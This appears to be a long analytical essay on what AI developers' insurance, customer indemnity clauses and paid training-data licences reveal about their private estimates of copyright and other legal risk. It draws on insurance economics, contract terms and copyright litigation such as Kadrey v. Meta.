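A valid test for adverse selection compares people who look the same to the insurer. Young drivers have more accidents than middle-aged ones, but the insurer knows their age and sets their premiums accordingly, so a difference between the two groups is not evidence of private information.

Suppose 1,000 drivers have the same age, car, town and driving record. Half buy comprehensive cover, and half buy only the legal minimum. If 60 of the drivers with comprehensive cover have accidents and 40 of the others do, the drivers may have known something about themselves that the insurer didn't. If 50 in each half have accidents, their choice of policy didn't help predict accidents.

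Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié applied a test of this kind to French car insurance in 2000 and found no link between how much cover similar drivers had and their risk of accidents. Puelz and Snow had found a link in 1994, but Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse argued in 2001 that it probably came from an incomplete statistical model. Using similar data from a Canadian insurer, they found no link once they allowed for non-linearities in how insurers set prices.

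That dispute also matters for comparisons of AI developers. If 18-year-old drivers are much riskier than a straight line through all ages would suggest, and also buy more cover, a crude adjustment for age will make it look as if drivers had private knowledge of their own risk. An outsider who adjusts crudely for developers' size could make the same mistake.

Unlike the French study, several other studies of car insurance did find a link between cover and risk. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, later extended the test to more general conditions and found a positive correlation in a French dataset. Such a link could arise because riskier drivers buy more cover, or because people with full cover drive less carefully. Some researchers have tried to separate these explanations by following drivers over time. Under many policies a claim raises the cost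 of the next claim, so drivers who respond to incentives should become more careful after an accident, whereas those who are bad at driving will carry on as before.

Cohen and Siegelman (2010) reviewed this research in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* and concluded that the link exists in some markets and groups of policies but not in others. The blog Healthcare Economist (2010) lists the reasons they gave, most of which could apply to AI developers.

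Some or all insurance buyers may lack useful private information. A developer knows what went into its training data, but not how a judge will rule on it. Buyers may also have information and fail to use it. A developer's researchers might find a worrying flaw in a model while the finance department renews the insurance without hearing about it.

An insurer may predict risk better than the buyer, even when the buyer has more facts. A car insurer has seen the records of many thousands of drivers, while a driver mostly knows only their own. No insurer has comparable experience with advanced AI. Attitudes to risk can also hide the link between risk and the amount of cover people buy, as they did in Finkelstein and McGarry's research on long-term care insurance. Institutional arrangements can hide it too. If a customer or an investor requires every developer to carry the same cover, the amount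 doesn't show what any of them believes.

The amount of cover can therefore reveal what the buyer knows and the insurer doesn't, which is what Chalmers and colleagues were looking for. The price can reveal what the insurer knows and other outsiders don't, as it seems to have done in Boyer's sample. When insurers have good data and set prices accordingly, the amount may be uninformative while the price is very informative. Someone trying to infer a developer's private estimate would ideally use the amount, because the developer chooses it, but the amount has the weaker record as a predictor.

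### Conditions for an informative contract

The more successful tests shared several features, including a large number of companies similar enough to compare. Core's study covered 110 companies and Boyer's covered 103, and both still had to adjust for many differences between the companies. There are only a handful of large AI developers, and they differ in obvious ways. For example, Google can cover losses with income from its huge advertising business, while Anthropic depends on selling AI.

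With 110 companies, a correlation of about 0.19 between premiums and risk is enough to meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. With five companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.88, even before adjusting for other factors. Even if premiums were unrelated to risk, ranking three developers by premium would match their true order of risk one time in six. Following the same few developers for many years would add less evidence than the number of years suggests, because a policy that a company renews out of habit is hardly a new observation.

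Researchers also need to know both the premium and how much cover it bought. Canadian companies typically disclosed the premium and the policy limit. Some companies in New York State disclosed only the premium, which Boyer considered too little to support any reasonable conclusion about risk. A $10 million premium is a rate of 5% on a $200 million policy but 1% on a $1 billion policy. Anthropic's prospectus reports rising costs for its directors' and officers' insurance, but costs can also rise because a company buys more cover.

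Outsiders can read an indemnity in full, but they can't see its price, because the developer includes that in the price of the model. The total fee for a data licence doesn't show how much of it the developer paid to avoid a lawsuit. None of the three AI contracts gives outsiders the price information that Canadian investors got from a company's annual documents.

Losses also have to recur, or insurers can't learn to price them and researchers can't check whether they did. Boyer cites surveys in which 20% of American companies had faced at least one lawsuit against their directors in the previous ten years. That is roughly 2% a year, so an insurer with 1,000 such clients would see about 20 sued each year. At the same rate, five AI developers would face about one such lawsuit between them per decade.

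Copyright comes closest to meeting this condition, because rights holders have sued developers many times. But those lawsuits are less useful than the same number of car accidents, which don't cause one another, because a single ruling on whether developers may train on copyrighted work could decide dozens of cases at once. The amounts also vary enormously. The average American settlement in a directors' and officers' case was $33 million in 2006–2007, according to Boyer, and Anthropic's copyright settlement was about 45 times that.

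A price can reflect a risk only if the contract covers it. Core argued that insurers had to charge for weak governance because they couldn't easily exclude it. They could refuse to pay if managers had acted in bad faith, but most lawsuits ended in settlements with no such finding, so insurers often paid. Insurers can exclude AI losses much more easily, and some have started to. An insurer that excludes those losses has no reason to charge for them, so its premium would be the same for a careful developer as for a reckless one.

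## Promises to defend customers, and the limits on them

In the spring of 2023, a business that accepted OpenAI's or Anthropic's public terms promised to protect the developer against lawsuits. By January 2024, both developers had reversed this and were promising to protect paying business customers, at least against copyright claims. In the meantime, no court had settled whether training the models was lawful, so the developers probably had some other reason for the change.

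### How the promises arrived

Zuva, which makes software for analysing contracts, read 13 sets of public terms in April and May 2023, including its own. Of the five companies that sold generative models, only Cohere indemnified its users. The other four, OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Stability AI, required their users to indemnify them. A user with a claim against OpenAI could recover up to twelve months' fees or $100, whichever was more. Anthropic's limit was six months' fees or $100. Zuva suspected that valuable customers had negotiated better terms.

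GitHub had made an earlier exception in June 2022, when, according to the law firm Proskauer, it agreed to indemnify users of its coding assistant, Copilot, if they turned on a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Adobe and Shutterstock made promises about their image generators in the summer of 2023. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, extended protection to its other Copilot products on 7 September, and IBM, Google and OpenAI made similar offers over the next two months. Anthropic announced its own indemnity on 19 December, effective 1 January 2024. By then, Proskauer considered protection against copyright claims standard for certain customers.

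Microsoft, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced their promises within 15 weeks. Competition seems a more likely reason than five legal departments each becoming more confident about copyright in the same autumn. Courts had thrown out parts of some lawsuits against developers, but most of the suits were still going. Once Microsoft had offered protection, customers could ask every other seller for the same. In the break-even calculation, this pressure raises B, the profit a developer gains from making the promise, but does not change p.

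OpenAI's promise also covered more than most earlier ones. Proskauer pointed out that the first indemnities applied to tools with fairly narrow uses, such as coding, while customers could build OpenAI's models into almost any software. OpenAI's lawyers are very unlikely to have had a precise estimate of the claims that might follow.

### Anthropic's clause, line by line

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain an indemnity that is short enough to go through in full.

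Anthropic's indemnity clause protects the customer, the customer's staff and anyone who takes over the contract, but not the customer's own clients. If an advertising agency uses Claude to write copy and a novelist sues the agency, Anthropic has to defend the agency. Anthropic hasn't promised to defend the shoe company that ran the advert if the novelist sues it too. The clause covers only paid use.

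Anthropic's duty to defend a customer begins when an outsider alleges that the customer's use of the service, or an output from it, violates an intellectual property right. Anthropic must pay to defend customers against weak claims as well as strong ones. The *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), effective that May, listed these rights as patents, trade secrets, trademarks and copyright. The current version covers any intellectual property right. Anthropic agreed to its copyright settlement with authors between the two versions, and its promise to customers is now, if anything, slightly wider.

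The clause covers claims about both training data and outputs. A training-data claim concerns the copying the developer did to build the model. An output claim concerns something the model produced, such as a paragraph that closely resembles a published one. Google separated the two when it announced its indemnities. Writing for Google Cloud, Suggs and Venables (2023) explained in *Shared fate* that only the promise about outputs was new. They wrote that Google already indemnified customers for training-data claims across all its services, but customers had wanted it to say so explicitly.

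The training-data promise probably costs Anthropic less than the output promise. Anthropic chose and copied the training data, so a novelist who objects to the copying has little reason to sue a customer such as an advertising agency. But if the agency publishes an advert that resembles the novel, it is an obvious defendant. The output promise is therefore a better clue to legal risk for outsiders.

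Anthropic pays for the defence, for court judgments and for settlements it has approved. It doesn't pay for the customer's other losses from the dispute, such as the cost of a campaign that the agency has to withdraw. Anthropic chooses the lawyers, directs the case and negotiates any settlement. The customer can reject a settlement only if the terms would require the customer to admit wrongdoing or liability, or to take on a continuing obligation. If the customer reports the claim late or fails to cooperate, and this does real damage to the defence, Anthropic no longer has to pay.

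The contract's liability cap doesn't apply to the indemnity. Anthropic disclosed its uncapped indemnities to investors in its October 2026 prospectus, but its public terms of May 2024 already had the same exemption, so the disclosure is poor evidence that Anthropic's view of the risk changed recently.

Anthropic can change the terms on 30 days' notice. Changes don't apply retroactively, so customers keep their protection for outputs they have already used, but Anthropic could withdraw its promise to defend customers before selling a new model that worried it. The promise is therefore evidence about the models on sale today, but very weak evidence about what Anthropic expects from later ones. OpenAI had less freedom under a May 2025 agreement, since replaced, which barred it from materially reducing its output indemnity without the customer's written consent. But it could end the contract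 and refund any prepaid fees if an infringement claim looked likely and there was no practical way to fix the problem.

In return, the customer must defend Anthropic against any outsider's claim related to the customer's inputs, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. This promise covers more kinds of harm than Anthropic's because it isn't limited to intellectual property. If someone uses a customer's app for a prohibited purpose and injures a bystander, who then sues Anthropic, the customer has to pay for Anthropic's defence, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach was to blame. Anthropic protects the customer against copyright claims, but for many safety harms the customer's indemnity is the only one in the contract, and it has no cap either.

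### What the carve-outs remove

The exceptions to Anthropic's indemnity have hardly changed since May 2024. They overlap heavily with the six in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 13 November.

| The claim arises because the customer... | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| knew, or should have known, about the infringement | Excluded | Excluded |
| disabled or ignored filters, citations or safety features | No separate carve-out | Excluded |
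| modified the output | Excluded | Excluded |
| combined the output with someone else's product | Excluded | Excluded |
| supplied infringing material as an input | Excluded | Excluded |
| used the output in trade in a way that violates a trademark | Excluded | Excluded |
| used a patented invention that the output contained | Excluded | No separate carve-out |

The carve-out for disabled filters spares the developer from paying for claims that a filter would have prevented, and it reduces the number of claims by giving customers a reason to leave the filters on. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* similarly requires customers who can configure the safety systems themselves to put specified safeguards in place or lose their protection.

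Both developers' indemnities exclude infringement that the customer knew about or should have known about. The "should have known" part could matter a great deal, because the works most likely to lead to a lawsuit are often well known, and a developer could argue that anyone would have recognised them.

Carve-outs for modified outputs affect ordinary customers, since few businesses publish a model's text without editing it. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification. If an agency changes the headline and a novelist complains about the third paragraph, Anthropic should still have to defend the agency. OpenAI's wording is harsher. Taken literally, its output indemnity stops applying once the customer has modified the output or used it with another company's product, even if that had nothing to do with the infringement. An agency that pasted the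 text into another firm's layout software might have lost its cover. A court or arbitrator might well read the words more generously, but the customer would have to argue for that reading.

The trademark carve-out excludes most trademark claims over outputs, because companies usually sue over a trademark when someone has used it to sell something. Under the patent carve-out, Anthropic would not defend a customer that used, for example, a manufacturing process that the model suggested but another company had already patented.

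OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both make customers responsible for their inputs. If a customer pastes in a rival's brochure and asks for something similar, it can't expect the developer to cover any resulting legal claim. OpenAI also excludes content from other companies' products offered through its service. Anthropic's contract has much the same effect because it defines such products as outside the service.

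Google uses a limit that the table leaves out. The wording collected in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* removes the protection if the customer keeps using an output after the rights holder complains about it. This reduces the size of a claim more than its probability, because the damages can't keep growing at Google's expense.

An invented example shows how much the carve-outs might matter together. Suppose a developer expects its customers to face 100 claims a year over outputs, at an average cost of $500,000, or $50 million in all. If the carve-outs exclude 25 claims over customers' own inputs, 20 over edited outputs, 15 over trademarks, 10 involving disabled filters and 10 involving knowing infringement, the developer pays for only the other 20, at a cost of $10 million. An extra $12 million of profit would be enough for it to make the promise. An outsider who knew about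 the $12 million but ignored the carve-outs would conclude that the developer expected less than $12 million of claims against its customers, when it expected $50 million.

### Models and products without cover

The cloud companies' first indemnities generally covered only the companies' own models, although the companies also sold access to models from other firms. This was still true in January 2024, and nearly three years later it has changed less than one might expect.

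In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed five foundation models that it indemnified, all of them Google's own. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors companies' terms, recorded that Amazon Web Services (AWS) added two agents and a product called Amazon Quick to its own list of indemnified products in August, alongside Amazon's Nova models. For models from other companies, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* refers customers to the seller's licence. Customers who use Claude through Amazon therefore have to look to Anthropic for an indemnity. Anthropic promised in December 2023 to extend its indemnity to them, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*.

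Microsoft is a partial exception, because it covers the outputs of OpenAI's models when customers run them on its Azure cloud service with the required safeguards. The licensing consultancy SAMexpert found that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, lose protection for that model's output unless the model runs on that service. SAMexpert also noticed that Microsoft had deleted a paragraph about the copyright commitment from one set of terms without listing the change, though the protection was still in force under another document. Anyone comparing only the two versions of those terms could easily have reported, wrongly, that Microsoft had withdrawn the protection.

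A cloud company may refuse to cover a rival's model even if it doesn't consider the model dangerous, because it didn't choose the training data, can't easily inspect that data and can't retrain the model if there is a problem. Priest's theory of warranties, in which each loss goes to whoever can prevent it most cheaply, predicts this refusal even if the rival's model is no riskier than the company's own.

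Differences between one developer's products are more interesting, because the company has the same lawyers and faces the same courts for all of them. OpenAI gives its output indemnity to customers who connect their software to its models and to buyers of the Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare versions of ChatGPT. The indemnity section doesn't extend it to ChatGPT Business, which is also a paid product. Price presumably explains the difference, since it's hard to see why the same model would infringe more often for one group of subscribers than for another.

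OpenAI also excludes test versions of its products and, since October 2026, a feature called Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from a written description. The Prompt-to-Voice exclusion looks more like a judgement about risk. Customers could use the feature to imitate a real person, which OpenAI's terms forbid without that person's consent. At the least, OpenAI seems to have decided that the extra sales from an indemnity would not be worth the expected claims. It may think claims are likely, or it may think few customers would pay for the protection yet because the feature is new. If OpenAI keeps the exclusion after the feature becomes popular, the first explanation will look more likely.

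### What developers refuse to promise

Business customers probably worry about wrong answers at least as much as about copyright. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. Its customers must warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would work broadly as documented, but did not promise accurate output. Under its current terms, customers who buy ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and use their own professional judgement about patients.

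When a customer has its own claim, the developer excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and caps the rest, usually at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a model's error causes $3 million in losses, all of them direct. A customer that pays $60,000 a year could recover at most 2% of that, while one that pays $6 million a year could recover all of it.

The size of the cap therefore depends on the customer's bill, and has no obvious connection to what the model might do. It has also barely changed. Zuva found a cap of twelve months' fees in OpenAI's terms in spring 2023, and the same figure appears in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), from November, in the 2025 agreement and, according to ConductAtlas, in the version dated January 2026. During that period, OpenAI went from selling a chatbot to selling agents that can make purchases. If the cap reflected OpenAI's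 estimate of how much harm its models could do, at least one of those versions would probably have a different number. Anthropic doubled its cap, from six months' fees to twelve, but it may only have been adopting the industry's usual term.

Both companies exempt their indemnities from the cap. OpenAI also exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct, according to the January 2026 version quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), while Anthropic's terms have no such exception. This difference reveals little about their private risk estimates, even though the companies compete for many of the same customers and both use Californian law for most of them, which makes their terms easier to compare. Courts often refuse to let a company limit its liability for gross negligence, and Anthropic's cap applies only as far as the law permits, so both contracts might lead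 to the same result.

Consumers get less protection than businesses. ConductAtlas reports that people who use OpenAI's services for free can recover no more than $100 for most types of claim, and that in April 2026 Anthropic's consumer terms still required users to pay its legal costs and damages in certain disputes. In those disputes the user indemnifies the developer, as business customers did in early 2023. The difference probably reflects bargaining power, since the model is unlikely to be safer in an office than at home. A large company can refuse to sign or go to a competitor, while few consumers consider indemnity when they choose a free chatbot.

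The newest limits concern agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to ConductAtlas' record, OpenAI updated its terms in September or October 2026 to add a section on "dots", its name for a type of autonomous agent. OpenAI makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including payments, and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. Anthropic makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which presumably includes what an agent does there.

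AWS promises to defend customers who use two of its agents if someone claims that an agent's output infringes intellectual property. This indemnity doesn't cover a customer's loss if the agent deletes their database.

### Why copyright gets better terms

The contrast suggests, with a little truth, that developers are fairly relaxed about copyright and nervous about everything else. Competition explains why so many developers made the same promise in one autumn, but it can't fully explain why they chose copyright. Customers would surely welcome a promise of accuracy too, and offering one would set a developer apart. None of these developers does so in its standard terms, so they must expect such a promise to cost more than customers would pay for it.

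Developers openly warn that their models make mistakes, so one would expect them to refuse to cover accuracy even if they believed exactly what they say in public. Suppose a customer sends a million requests a year and one answer in a thousand contains an error that costs $100. A full warranty would almost certainly cost the developer about $100,000 a year for that customer alone. The customer can often avoid the loss more cheaply by checking the answers that matter.

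The size of a loss caused by an agent depends largely on what the customer allows the agent to do. An agent that can read a calendar is unlikely to cause a loss of $1 million, but one that can approve payments might. The developer sells the same model for both uses and may not know how each customer has set it up. A standard indemnity would make cautious customers pay for the risks that careless ones take. OpenAI may also be worried about its agents for reasons it hasn't published, but its refusal doesn't show whether it is.

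Copyright is different, because customers would often not recognise a passage from an obscure novel, while the developer can remove works from the training data, add filters or buy licences. Under Priest's theory, the developer should take on that risk even if it is fairly high.

The developer may also want to control the lawsuits. If a small customer defended an output claim badly and lost, the ruling could help rights holders in their much larger cases against the developer. Suppose such a ruling would add $200 million to the developer's expected losses, and better lawyers would reduce the chance of losing from 50% to 30%. Running the defence would then be worth $40 million to the developer, even if customers paid nothing extra for the indemnity.

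On this reasoning, a generous indemnity could be a sign of worry rather than confidence. A developer that feared a disastrous ruling would gain a lot from controlling its customers' cases, while one with no serious lawsuits of its own would gain little. There is no direct evidence that any developer reasoned this way, and the contracts' wording offers only weak support. Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave control of the defence to whichever side was paying for it, so a customer that had to indemnify the developer would get the same right. That looks more like ordinary contract drafting than a plan to manage test cases.

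A simpler explanation is that rights holders prefer to sue the developer, which chose the training data and has far more money than most of its customers. Anthropic could think that it would probably lose a copyright case of its own, but that rights holders were unlikely to sue an advertising agency for using Claude. Its settlement would then be consistent with its customer indemnity. We can infer from the indemnity an upper limit on what Anthropic expects to pay for claims against its customers, after the carve-outs, but not on what it expects to pay for claims against itself.

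Later events could eventually help show which of these explanations is right. If rights holders began to sue business users in large numbers and the developers kept their promises unchanged, that would be much better evidence of confidence than anything in the present terms. If the developers quickly added carve-outs, that would suggest the promises had depended on customers not using them.

### Whether the promises have cost anything

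No developer appears to have announced a payment to a customer under one of these indemnities, which is consistent with how rarely businesses that only use AI appear in the lawsuit records so far. Developers could still have paid without announcing it, because they control the settlements and could resolve a claim before it reached court. Disputes with customers about whether a carve-out applies would also go to private arbitration under both companies' terms. But a large payment would be hard to keep quiet, so the total paid so far is probably small.

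Without claims, the carve-outs also remain untested. Customers can't yet cite a ruling on what they should have known about an output, or on how much editing OpenAI's wording allows.

Developers' costs could rise suddenly, because many customers use the same model. If a court found that a popular model reproduced protected work, rights holders could bring similar claims against thousands of businesses at once. If 100,000 customers each faced a $1 million claim, the total would be $100 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its record share offering. Zuva raised this possibility in 2023 and compared it with asbestos litigation. It thought the liability could far exceed any insurance the developer held. If the developer goes bankrupt, its customers have to pay the claims themselves.

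## Fees paid for training data

Developers can reduce their legal risk over training data by buying licences, but a developer worried about copyright can still refuse to buy them, partly because a licence may weaken its defence in other cases. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had signed more than a dozen licences with news publishers and Anthropic had signed none. Internal documents from two lawsuits suggest that this difference is not reliable evidence that OpenAI was more worried.

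### What a licence fee pays for

A licence fee buys access to the material and a release from a possible lawsuit. It may also pay for the right to show extracts to users, for goodwill among publishers, or for keeping the material from rivals. Only the amount paid for the release depends on the developer's estimate of legal risk.

As in the earlier $20 million example, the lowest probability consistent with the deal is the part of the fee that pays for the release divided by the cost of the lawsuit. If the other benefits are worth the whole fee, that minimum is zero.

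Thirteen authors sued Meta over the books it used for training. In its brief for the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta (2025) argued that developers may pay for well-organised or private data even when they don't need permission to use it. Its example was an agreement for access to legal opinions in the public domain, which anyone may copy. Meta had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the example is fair.

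Anthropic's first news licence looks similar. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the deal, under which Claude gave users up-to-the-minute polling data from the Associated Press on election night in November 2026. Copyright protects the way someone expresses a fact but not the fact itself, so repeating poll numbers carries little copyright risk. No news publisher had sued Anthropic, though many had blocked its web crawlers. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Claude had struggled with questions about current events because of the blocks. Anthropic was therefore probably paying almost entirely for access.

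Keeping material from rivals seems to be only a small part of why developers pay for it. News Corp has licensed its articles to both OpenAI and Meta, and the AP has sold material to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A rich developer might still gain if paying for data became normal, since smaller competitors would struggle to afford it.

Some of the payment may not be in cash. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers commonly get to use the developer's technology in their own products. If $50 million of a $250 million deal were software credits that cost the developer $10 million to provide, the deal would cost the developer $210 million.

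### The known deals

Most of the known prices come from leaks. Meta and News Corp confirmed in March 2026 that they had signed a deal, but the price comes from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns (Roush, 2026, *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*). TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* gives the reported value of News Corp's earlier agreement with OpenAI.

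OpenAI's agreement with Disney covered characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025) described what the agreement included. The deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, as Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026) reported. The table relies on reports from the time for the older deals with Axel Springer, Reddit, HarperCollins and The New York Times.

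| Deal | Reported price | Length | Rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Axel Springer, December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros | Three years | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT | Press reports, 2023 |
| Google and Reddit, early 2024 | About $60 million a year | Two to three years | Live access to users' posts, including for training | Reuters; Reddit's prospectus |
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | More than $250 million in total | Five years | Articles in answers, and use in improving products | TheWrap; the companies' announcement |
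| Microsoft and HarperCollins, November 2024 | $5,000 a book, shared with the author | Three years | Training on selected non-fiction, if the author agrees | Bloomberg; the Authors Guild |
| Amazon and The New York Times, May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | Training, and extracts in products such as Alexa | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI and Disney, December 2025 | Disney to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI | Three years, but off after about three months | More than 200 characters, without actors' likenesses or voices | Bloomberg Law; Gizmodo |
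| Meta and News Corp, March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | New articles in answers, and training on archives | Roush |
| Anthropic and the AP, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Election-night polling data | Ehsan |

News Corp's chief executive still named OpenAI and Meta as partners in November 2026. The Axel Springer and Reddit deals expire by early 2027, if the reports were right. Renewals would be useful evidence, because the developers already have the old material and now know more about how courts treat training. If a developer paid the same amount again for an archive it had already copied, the payment would be harder to explain as a fee for access alone.

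Unlike the other deals, the Disney deal concerned what the model produced. A video of Mickey Mouse is a much more obvious target for a lawsuit than a training file, so the legal release was probably valuable to OpenAI. But the companies combined the licence with an investment, so there is no separate fee to analyse. OpenAI no longer had the product that needed the characters, so the deal's end is not evidence that either company changed its view of the law.

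Newer deals focus less on training, a shift that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licences, explains in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) thinks that the big agreements are slowing down, while buyers are starting to pay when a publisher's content appears in an answer. However, Meta bought training rights from News Corp in March. It has also signed a multi-year licence with the magazine publisher Condé Nast, which a former Condé Nast chief executive disclosed, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

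Under its 2026 deal with Reach, publisher of the British newspaper the Mirror, Amazon pays according to how much it uses the content. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported that in November Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence with similar pricing. Payments under that licence take account of how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

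These deals are easier to interpret because a payment that rises each time an article appears in an answer is mostly a payment for the article. If a developer paid $10 million a year plus a charge for each use, an outsider could reasonably treat the $10 million as the most it was paying for the release. The decline of training rights is harder to interpret. Developers may have become more confident that they can train without permission, or they may already have copied most of what they wanted.

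### One deal worked through

Meta's deal with News Corp is a useful example because it has a reported price and covers both training and new articles. Meta would pay $50 million a year for three years, or $150 million in total. Suppose a lawsuit from News Corp would otherwise cost Meta either $500 million or $2 billion. Both figures are invented, as are the values for the other benefits.

| Value of everything except the release | Left over for the release | Lowest probability if a lawsuit costs $500 million | Lowest probability if it costs $2 billion |
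|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| $140 million | $10 million | 2% | 0.5% |
| $120 million | $30 million | 6% | 1.5% |
| $75 million | $75 million | 15% | 3.75% |
| $0 | $150 million | 30% | 7.5% |

Lowering the estimated value of access by a seventh, from $140 million to $120 million, would triple the implied probability. Nobody outside Meta can estimate what fresh news is worth to its chatbot that precisely. The fee is also stated as "up to" an amount, so Meta may pay less. If it pays $40 million a year, the total falls to $120 million, and the implied probability in the third row would fall from 6% to 0%.

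A positive result still wouldn't show that Meta expected to lose, because being sued is expensive even for the winner. The New York Times reported $4 million in AI litigation costs in one quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan. If Meta expected to spend $4 million a quarter on its own lawyers for three years, avoiding the case would save it $48 million, and it could pay that much for the release even if it were certain it would win.

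Outsiders also don't know which copyright claims Meta's fee covers. A licence for the next three years need not cover articles that a company copied years ago, and this one may not. If it doesn't, the fee would not reflect the risk from Meta's past training, even if Meta regards that as its biggest copyright problem.

Book licences allow a cruder check. HarperCollins offered $5,000 a book in the deal Microsoft signed in 2024. Damages for wilful infringement could then reach $150,000 a book, so a 3.3% chance of paying that much would have justified the whole $5,000. Ehsan puts Anthropic's later $1.5 billion copyright settlement at roughly $3,000 a book. Even a developer certain of paying $3,000 would have no reason to spend $5,000 just to avoid it, but Microsoft didn't have that settlement figure when it signed.

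### Why a worried developer may refuse to buy

The calculation so far treats each licence as a separate purchase. In the United States, buying one licence can affect the developer's other lawsuits.

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the most important is usually whether the copying harms the market for the original. If publishers were already selling licences for the same use, a rights holder can argue that the copying deprived it of a fee. A developer can respond that no such market exists, but this is difficult to argue if it has been buying licences itself.

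*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by the writers suing Meta, made this argument at length. It cited a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, which had copied journal articles that publishers licensed for such copying. It also cited a case in which a magazine's earlier purchases of similar pictures helped prove there was a market for them. In February 2025 a Delaware judge had recognised a potential market for text to train legal AI.

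Suppose a developer can buy a licence from a publisher for $20 million and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing a $500 million case to that publisher. The licence would save it $50 million on average. But the developer also faces $5 billion of claims from others, and buying the licence might raise its chance of losing those from 10% to 11%, which would add $50 million to its expected losses. The licence would then cost it $70 million in total, so it should refuse. An outsider who didn't account for the other claims would infer from the refusal that the developer put its chance of losing to the publisher below 4%, when it believed 10%.

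The same developer might also pay publishers but avoid calling the payment a licence. According to Tobitt, Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, don't mention licensing and build on existing commercial partnerships. Google may have chosen that description because of its lawsuits, or the description may simply be accurate.

Two judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California weakened this incentive in June 2025. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), William Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop but held that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to it. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled in the Meta case. *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs' argument about lost licence fees was circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible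 fee, so if losing that fee always counted as harm, the market-harm factor would favour the owner in every case.

Other courts don't have to agree. Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in New York in May 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects damage to the licensing market to be one of the central issues. More than 80 copyright suits against AI companies are pending, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. Publishers can also use deals with one developer as evidence against another. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI, which gave it another example of a working licensing market.

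Meta signed with News Corp about nine months after Judge Chhabria ruled in its favour. The ruling may have made it safer to buy licences. But Chhabria also warned that training on copyrighted work without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because models could flood the market with competing books and articles. That warning may have prompted Meta to buy. Meta may also just have wanted news for its chatbot.

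### What Meta's employees wrote

The *Kadrey* documents show some of the reasoning that does not appear in a contract. Meta wanted books because they are long, consistent and well written, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In October 2022 the company downloaded LibGen, an online collection of pirated books, to test how much books would improve its models. It planned to license those books or similar ones if they proved useful.

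The talks with publishers went badly. Meta said that the publishers often lacked the rights, had too few suitable titles or wanted unrealistic sums. Chhabria's account partly supports Meta's. He wrote that authors usually held the rights to license their books for AI training, that some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and that only one proposed a price.

Meta decided to train on copies of books from LibGen in spring 2023, after employees had taken the question to Mark Zuckerberg. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books available from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing.

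By then Meta already had the text, so a licence would have given it little beyond the legal release. If Meta had been free to buy at a known price, its refusal would show that it valued the release at less than that price. For instance, a company that refuses to pay $100 million to avoid a $2 billion loss must think the loss is less than 5% likely.

But Meta may have had a different reason for refusing. In an internal message, someone at Meta warned that if the company licensed a single book, "we won’t be able to lean into the fair use strategy", according to the *Plaintiffs’ Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The writer evidently thought that buying could damage Meta's defence. Meta could have refused for that reason even if its estimate was much higher than 5%.

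The message is only one piece of evidence, and the authors' lawyers chose it because it helped their case. Meta also signed four small book deals in 2023, which seems inconsistent with a strict rule against licensing even one book. Still, price alone seems unlikely to explain why Meta gave up on licensing. Meta projected at least $460 billion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, and $100 million is about 0.02% of that. Delay and legal strategy probably mattered more than the fees.

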